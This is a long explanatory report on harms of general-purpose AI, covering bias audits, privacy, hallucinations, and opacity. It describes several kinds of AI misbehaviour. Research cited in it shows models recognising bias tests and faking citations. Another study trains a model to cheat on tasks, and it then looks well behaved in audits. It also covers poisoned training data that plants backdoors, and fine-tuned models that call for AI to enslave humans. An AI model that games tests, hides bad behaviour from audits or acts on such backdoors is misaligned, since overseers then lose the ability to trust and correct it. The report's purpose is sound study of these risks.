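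Wrong output is harder to deal with than no output. Suppose an update makes a popular model misread a common abbreviation in prescriptions. Every product built on the model may start making the error on the same day while appearing to work normally. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a less useful check than it seems. Once somebody notices the error, though, one update to the model can correct it in every product.

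In finance, AI agents could act on a shared error before anyone notices. Banks and regulators normally rely on institutions not all getting into trouble at once, so that when one loses money the others can absorb the shock. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that this protection fails if many agents run on the same model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

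A standard formula from portfolio theory shows the basic problem. Suppose n agents have equally variable losses, and the correlation between the losses of any two is ρ. The variability of their average loss, as a share of one agent's, is:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With no correlation, 100 agents reduce the variability to 10% and 10,000 agents reduce it to 1%. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 agents reduce it to about 46%, and 10,000 agents only to about 45%. Adding agents stops helping because none of them can offset a fault they all share. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the average loss in the worst cases, the measure that matters most for a financial crisis.

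Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that react to one another. If one agent sells an asset and others treat the sale as a warning, a small mistake can grow even if the agents share no fault. Dividing agents into separate groups can slow this spread, but it does not help when every group runs on the same faulty model. A shared model also gives attackers more to gain, because one successful trick may work on every agent. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance.

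That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the theory to real data as the main unsolved problem. Their claim that monitoring cannot prevent irreversible harm also depends on the assumption that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption is reasonable for a payment that settles in a second, but not for a large loan that waits a day for approval. Delaying the riskiest actions might therefore achieve some of what they want from limits on shared models, without requiring any bank to use a less accurate model.

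## Dependence on data: bias, personal information and tampering

A shared model repeats its errors wherever people use it, and many of those errors come from the training data. Suppose that nine out of ten sentences in the data that refer back to a nurse use "she". Training adjusts the model until it gives "she" a probability of about 90%, because that makes its predictions most accurate. Training does not check whether the pattern is fair or still true. The finished system may even exaggerate the pattern, because if it always picks the most likely word, it will use "she" for every nurse.

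A model can learn personal details the same way it learns other patterns. If a name and a phone number appear together often enough in its training data, it can learn to produce the number after the name. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing what a model learns.

### Proxies for a protected trait

Deleting a protected trait, such as sex or race, from the data rarely prevents discrimination, because other features carry much of the same information. Researchers call these features proxies. For example, a graduation date is a proxy for age, and a postcode in a segregated city is a proxy for race.

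Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs. Recruiters interview 50% of the men and 30% of the women. They ignore career breaks, which 5% of the men and 40% of the women have had. A developer trains a model on these decisions, leaving out the applicants' sex. In the training data, 32% of applicants with a career break got an interview, compared with 42% of those without one. If the model scores new applicants at these rates, men average 41.8% and women 38.2%.

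One proxy has therefore restored 3.5 points of the original 20-point gap. It also newly penalises men with career breaks, whose score falls from 50% to 32%. A language model that reads a whole CV can use dozens of such proxies, including hobbies and choice of words.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, 2,484 CVs in twelve versions each. The versions kept the same work history, education and skills but changed the name, title, pronouns, memberships and a few descriptive phrases to suggest a different sex or ethnic group. When estimating a salary from the whole profile, every model gave the male versions 1% to 2.8% more on average than the female ones.

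In a further test on 300 of the CVs, the researchers varied the descriptive phrases separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where those three had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the phrases explained the rest. Hiding the applicants' names would therefore have left much of the gap. Some of the phrases may be legitimately relevant to pay, though, because a "technical lead" and a "people manager" do different jobs.

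Deleting every proxy for a protected trait would also delete information that employers need, such as years of experience. Without a record of the trait itself, nobody can easily compare outcomes across groups.

### Dialect prejudice

The way people write can be a proxy for race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how language models respond to African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked twelve versions of five language models about the person who had written each text, without mentioning race. They repeated the test with unpaired tweets, because people who speak differently often write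 about different things too.

The models associated the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since 1933. The models also linked speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs that require a degree, such as professor or economist.

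In an imaginary trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the sentence was either life or death, the models chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These percentages show that dialect alone changed the decisions, but they do not predict real verdicts because no court works like this.

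Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, whose training included human ratings of its answers. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 gave much more favourable descriptions than GPT-3, but its hidden associations with the dialect had not measurably improved. The researchers' explanation is that developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it, but had not included examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. A test that only asked about race would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

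### Audits of newer models

All the models in that study are now obsolete, and newer ones give very different results in tests that change only the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The models decided whether to offer a phone interview.

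GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human recruiters. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most later models also preferred women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, but they did not test this explanation, and only one of the models they studied predates 2024.

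Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty against Black applicants as large as the biggest penalty an earlier study of charitable aid had found for any group. The lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

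The models also recognised the more obvious tests. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ties are little evidence either way of whether the models changed their answers because they recognised a test, since they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on applications of varying quality, which disguised the test. In those comparisons, being first on the list helped an applicant about as much as any difference in race did.

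Bias against dialects has been harder to reduce. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated the tweets in African American English as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate. The gap generally widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking candidates, and for DeepSeek-V3 it grew by about half. Unlike in the 2024 study, naming the dialect often made the bias worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports bias against every German dialect it covers, on every trait except friendliness.

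Some effects of dialect are favourable. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small models refused fewer requests in African American English or Singapore English than in standard English, and gave answers slightly closer to a reference text. But the answers were more negative on subjects such as politics and religion. Users who stated in standard English that they were Black got more refusals.

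The name audits cover newer models than the dialect studies do, so the models' age may explain part of the contrast. The contrast also fits the explanation that Hofmann and colleagues gave, since developers have known for years that auditors test models by swapping names.

### Whether models are easier to correct than people

Defenders of automated decisions argue that bias in a model is easier to find and fix than bias in people, and the hiring audits support this argument. The field experiment with human recruiters required about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, whereas an auditor can give a model the same application thousands of times, changing one word. Bias in models can also change quickly. Gao and colleagues found that the preference for white names had disappeared from later models within about a year. By contrast, a review of more than 140 experiments in 30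 countries, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that racial discrimination in hiring had changed little over time.

Correcting bias is less reliable than measuring it. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap for only about half of the traits and widened it for some others, such as intelligence. Corrections can also overshoot, leading employers who rely on the model to discriminate against different people. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models given realistic details about the employer favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

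The result of a bias test also depends on the question used. Most of the later models in one audit preferred women for interviews, while the older models in another estimated higher salaries for men, so a provider could pass the first test and fail the second. The argument is therefore convincing for a bias that someone has defined and measures again after each update, but much weaker for biases nobody has thought to look for, which a widely used tool can spread to many employers at once.

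### Memorisation

A model can threaten privacy in two ways. It can repeat text from its training data (memorisation), or it can work out facts about a person from clues (inference), even if those facts appear nowhere in its training data.

Memorisation is easiest to measure with books, because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025, whose providers had added safeguards against reproducing memorised text. Once the researchers had got round its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in some cases produced entire books almost word for word, with a score of 95.8% in one example.

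These results show that a model can store long passages, but they are poor evidence of how often it will reveal personal details, because a popular book appears on the web many times, in full or in quotations, while a private person's address may appear only once. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also reports that researchers could sometimes extract passages from a model whose developers had almost certainly not used the collection of pirated books in question, probably because other websites had quoted those passages. Similarly, leaving a web page out of the training data does not keep out personal details that other pages have copied from it.

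### Identifying anonymous people

Many people discuss their health, employer or politics online under a pseudonym. An investigator could often identify them from details such as a home town, a former job and an unusual hobby, but the work took hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it cheaply.

Researchers began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. About nine out of ten of the names it gave were right, and the process cost $1 to $4 per profile.

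These users were easier to identify than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying hard to stay anonymous. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge these matches themselves.

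For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a system that summarises posts, looks for similar profiles, compares the best candidates and gives its answer a confidence score. They used it to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. People who post more are easier to find. Another test linked two halves of the same Reddit user's comments about films, with the threshold set so that 90% of answers were correct. The system found 3% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

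Wrong matches can be as harmful as correct ones, and they become more common when most of the people an attacker is looking for are not in the data at all. The researchers give this formula for precision, the share of answers that are correct:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the data, T is the share of those people whom the system identifies correctly, and M is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match to whom it assigns one anyway. Suppose T is 50% and both M and F are 1%. If everyone has a match, precision, the share of the system's identifications that are correct, is 98%. If only one person in 100 has a match, precision falls to 33%, so two out of three accusations are against the wrong person.

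An attacker can avoid some of this by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could find about 9% of matchable users, with 90% of its matches correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. But an abusive former partner or a government looking for a dissident may not be that careful.

The researchers doubt that providers can block such searches, because each step resembles ordinary summarising or ranking. As with phishing, the lower cost extends an old harm from a few valuable targets to anyone who writes regularly under a pseudonym.

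### Erasing one person from a model

EU data protection law lets people ask an organisation to correct or erase their personal data. An employee can find and delete a person's record in a database, but a trained model has no such record, because each training example slightly changes billions of parameters and each parameter reflects a vast number of examples.

The surest remedy is to delete the person's data and retrain the model from scratch, but no provider will spend months and large sums of money on a single request. If developers train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, they need to retrain only one part. This is practical for small models, but dividing the data tends to make a language model worse.

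Most research on "unlearning" therefore studies shortcuts, usually further training that makes the model less likely to produce certain text. These methods often stop a model from answering direct questions about the material, but researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten text by rephrasing the question, fine-tuning the model again or merely compressing its parameters. The methods can also damage related knowledge. Providers can instead filter the output, for instance by blocking answers about a named person. A filter works immediately, but it leaves the model unchanged and may also block answers about other people with the same name.

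Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return about a month later, after OpenAI had given people ways to object to the use of their data and to have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI told the authority that correcting inaccurate information was technically impossible at the time.

European data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store such data, so people's data rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, took a stricter view: a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to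 judge this case by case, and they can order a developer that broke the law to erase the training data or even the model.

The Board's test makes sense because it depends on what someone can extract from a model, which researchers can measure, rather than on what "storing" means. It also gives providers a reason to test for memorisation before release. But it does little about inference. Lermen and colleagues' system works from public posts, so it could still identify a person whose data every provider had completely erased.

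### Tampering with training data

Attackers can also plant text online in the hope that a developer will collect it, a tactic researchers call data poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, rather than a certain percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed the latter, which would have protected large models because even 0.1% of their training text is an impractical amount to plant. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch,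 with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

One hundred documents were not enough to create a reliable backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the smallest model trained on the standard amount of data, 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the text. For the largest, they made up 0.00016%, a share more than 20 times smaller, but the effect was similar. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The number of documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers tampered with fine-tuning data.

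The study is more a warning about the method than evidence of a present danger. Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, and Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research found it harder to plant more damaging behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

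An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, because developers discard much of what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks whether text planted across many web pages survives collection and filtering. Earlier work focused on a few sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set.

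Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because attackers must act first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This is true of developers who know roughly what to look for. Finding 250 unfamiliar documents among many millions is much harder. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot see the training data.

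## Unreliability: false statements and behaviour that changes

Language models can state falsehoods even if every sentence in their training data is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It hallucinated a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

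### Why models state falsehoods fluently

Broad training teaches a model to produce plausible text. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. If the birthday appears only once in the training data, or never, the model may learn that a date belongs in the sentence without learning which one.

Kalai and colleagues analyse this by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half errors picked at random. A model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

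rate of false statements when writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes when sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. If both terms are close to zero, a model that sorts 10% of the pile incorrectly will write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

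The factor of two arises because true statements make up only half of the pile. Suppose a model gives very low probabilities to 20% of the true statements. It will missort these, which are 10% of the pile. If it is well calibrated, it will also write low-probability statements about 20% of the time, and nearly all of those are false. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* attributes the doubling to mistakes that accumulate from word to word, but the proof does not depend on how a model produces its text.

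For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear only once in the training data sets a minimum error rate for a base model (one that has had only broad training). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a margin that shrinks as the data grow. In this example, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

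The proof assumes error-free training data. Real data contain mistakes that models can repeat, so the result is conservative. The proof's assumption that models are well calibrated matters more. Broad training tends to improve calibration, but post-training often worsens it, so the lower bound applies only to base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Live Science therefore overstates the result when it calls hallucinations "mathematically inevitable".

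### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but developers also want high scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero.

As a remedy, they propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

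*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model replied to every question twice and gave no final answer if the two replies disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but right answers also fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. In tests that stated the scoring rule in the question and adapted the method to it, the method improved every model's score, whether or not errors carried a penalty. Without the method, all four models scored below zero under the heavier penalties, which is worse than never answering.

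This supports the claim that current tests discourage a useful fix, but it does not prove that test scores cause hallucinations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for more direct evidence using 900 questions on law, science and medicine. In a group of open-weight models, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but generally not in the base models. However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may also have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven".

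The main objection to the remedy is commercial. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in Live Science that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, and that checking confidence takes more computing. The point about computing is right, since the method above runs a model three times per question instead of once. The 30% figure is less convincing, because it comes from an analysis of rare facts, and people also ask chatbots to edit letters and explain fractions. Lawyers and doctors would probably accept more refusals than casual users.

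### Current hallucination rates

A model has no single hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model in late 2026, with 79% of its answers right. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 67, so about 12% were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

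These figures use different denominators. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is more than half (12 out of 21), although it got only about one in eight of all questions wrong. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, presumably because it usually declines questions it can't answer correctly.

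| Test | System | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 4% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | The same | About 57% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Wrong answers among all questions | About 12% |
| SimpleQA, published 2026 | GPT-5 | Wrong answers among all questions | 44% |
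| Legal research questions, published 2025 | Commercial tools with search | Answers containing a hallucination | 17–33% |

The last row comes from a study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Rates also vary because test designers choose hard questions, some tests allow web search, and researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 medical sources and could not combine their results, partly for this reason.

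Companies' own figures can be hard to check. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

### Invented court cases

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

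About 59% of the US entries involve people representing themselves, who often receive only a warning. Lawyers account for 587 entries. By Vaquill's count, 116 of these record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, and some payments cover the other side's legal fees. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly.

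As with other incident counts, the threefold rise in ten months is partly due to more attention, in this case from judges. The database also cannot provide an error rate.

False statements by AI can affect people who never used it. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case because the order and the prosecutor's material contained invented cases. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. These errors affect the right to a fair hearing, because a party cannot properly answer an argument based on a case that nobody can find. People without lawyers can also harm their own cases. An Iowa appeals court refused to consider one such litigant's arguments because they lacked valid authority.

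### People falsely described as criminals

In 2024, a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children. The reply also included accurate details, such as his home town and the number of children he has. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes this case and another in which ChatGPT falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist.

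Both cases affect a person's reputation, which the right to private life protects. EU data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, which matters because defamation can be difficult to prove. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the accusation had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. A complaint about inaccurate data does not require proof that anyone believed the statement. But the model is hard to correct, so in practice a provider may just block the answer instead.

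### Invented speech in transcripts

Hallucinations also occur when a system's input contains the correct information. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on 13,140 short recordings. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38% of these hallucinations were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim about someone. Whisper transcribed one remark about a boy and an umbrella as a story about killing people.

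Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, than for other speakers (1.7% compared with 1.2%). This is probably because people with aphasia pause longer, and Whisper sometimes filled silence with words. The difference affects equal treatment as well as safety, because a doctor or a court may rely on the transcript. Koenecke and colleagues did not find similar invented text in the competing products they tested, and Whisper had improved by the end of 2023.

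The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used a medical transcription tool based on Whisper. Its developer had adapted the model for medicine, so the 1% rate may not apply. But the tool deleted the original recordings, so a doctor who suspected an error could not check the transcript against the audio.

### Changes after release

Providers can change a product's behaviour without retraining the model. In July 2025, xAI changed the standing instructions for Grok's account on X, telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, and said they had been active for 16 hours.

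The posts attacked the dignity and equal treatment of Jewish people in front of a large audience. A safety test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem, because a few lines of text outside the model caused it. Providers also replace the models themselves. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made ChatGPT too agreeable.

### Bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning

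Adapting a model for one task can change its behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or violence.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The rate was about 5% for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, it reached about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Because the researchers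 chose questions that brought out the effect, these figures show that it exists but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Control experiments help explain the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user requested it for a security class, also behaved normally. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than its flaws. The researchers also gave a model a backdoor, so that it wrote insecure code only after a certain phrase. Its hostile answers also appeared only after that phrase.

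Researchers later found the effect with other kinds of data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity that they linked to villainous characters in the training data. Strengthening the pattern made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on harmful answers makes the model imitate the kind of character who would give them.

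The same OpenAI team found that a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. This helps a company that knows it has a problem, but a company that fine-tunes a model for coding may never ask it about anything else, and so may not discover the problem.

### Approving a product that changes

Safety checks before sale suit products that stay the same. A chatbot can change after sale, because its provider can quickly rewrite the instructions it follows and a deployer can fine-tune it. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

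It is hard to tell in advance which changes are substantial. The change to Grok's instructions was only a few lines long, and Betley and colleagues' training data concerned a single skill. Neither change would have seemed substantial judged by its size or stated purpose. A better approach is to run the same broad set of tests after every change, including changes to instructions, then release the new version to a few users first and keep the old one ready to restore.

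Even broad tests can miss a problem. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model's bad behaviour spread far beyond those tasks, but in the usual automated audit it appeared as well behaved overall as before. Updates also repair faults, as they seem to have done with Whisper, so banning them would not be safer. Regulators therefore need to monitor products in use as well as approve them before sale.

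### Whether better models mean less harm

Newer models make fewer factual errors than early ones, and web search lets them look up many facts they never learned. Tests are improving too. The main score on AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit on its legal test for work that contains a material hallucination. Charlotin has also built software that checks whether a cited case exists.

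Checking that cited cases exist catches only some errors. Charlotin's database also records false quotations from real cases and real cases that do not support the argument, which are harder to detect. Models with search can still make errors, because the search can retrieve the wrong document or the model may misread the right one. Specialist legal products with search are among the tools that have produced invented citations.

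People may also check answers less as models improve. Li and colleagues argue that higher accuracy can encourage blind trust, though they support this more with reasoning than with measurement. Suppose a model was wrong 10% of the time, and users checked 80% of its answers and caught every error they checked. Two errors per 100 answers got through. If the error rate falls to 2% but users now check only 20% of answers, 1.6 errors per 100 get through. Users are only slightly better protected, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors. If they also ask twice as many questions, they act on more false answers than before.

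These numbers are invented, and no good measurements exist of how much less people check as accuracy rises. Cases recorded in the court database multiplied while models were improving, which is some reason for concern. A more accurate model is still clearly better for someone who would otherwise have had worse information or none. The danger is greatest where a single false statement can do serious damage and the person it harms never sees it, as with a line in a medical record or a background check.

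## Opacity: harms that are hard to notice, prove and contest

Opacity can hide how an output was produced, or that AI was involved at all. It rarely hurts anyone directly, but it makes other harms last longer and leaves more of them unrepaired. For example, someone who loses a flat because of a false statement in a background check cannot challenge the error until they find out about it.

### Four kinds of opacity

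Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. Its owner may keep it secret, people may lack the skill to read it, and even experts may be unable to follow how a machine-learning model works. A more basic problem is that people may not know that anyone used an algorithm.

| Kind of opacity | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
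| Hidden use | A tenant does not know that software scored the application | A duty to tell people |
| Secrecy | The software company refuses to disclose its method | Disclosure to the tenant, a regulator or a court |
| Lack of skill | The landlord has the documentation but cannot understand it | Plain explanations and independent experts |
| Technical opacity | The developer cannot say why the model gave this score | Better tests, research into models' inner workings, or a simpler model |

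Reducing technical opacity requires scientific progress, but laws, training and money can reduce the other three kinds. General-purpose AI tends to worsen all four. An employee can paste an application into a chatbot without telling the applicant or even the employer. The model's provider keeps secrets from the deployer, and a model with billions of parameters is much harder to follow than a formula with ten inputs.

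### From harm to remedy

To get a harm put right, a victim has to notice it, obtain evidence, show what caused it and persuade someone to provide a remedy. Suppose a scoring system wrongly rejects 100 people a month. One in five suspects an error, half of those obtain evidence, half of those can show that the system was the cause, and half of those win a remedy. That makes 2.5 successful complaints a month. If a regulator investigates after ten successful complaints, the system will have wrongly rejected 400 people over four months by then.

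Now suppose the applicants don't know about the software, so only one in 50 suspects an error. Successful complaints fall to one every four months. The investigation starts after 40 months, by which time the system has wrongly rejected 4,000 people. In the formula for added harm, opacity has lowered the share of harm repaired (r). It has also raised the number of harmful occasions (N), because nobody stopped the system.

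These numbers are invented, and real scandals seldom come to light through a steady accumulation of complaints. One persistent lawyer or journalist can expose a harm even when the system behind it is very opaque, as happened in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government covers part of the childcare costs of working and studying parents, up to 96% for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so families may have to pay some of the money back.

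In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to score how likely each application was to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model using official documents. The model was partly self-learning, meaning it could adjust its own workings with experience. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended its payments and an official reviewed the application by hand. The official could not see which information had produced the score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

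The model did a single job in a single agency and was not general-purpose AI. The case is relevant here because several official investigations documented how opacity prolonged a harm.

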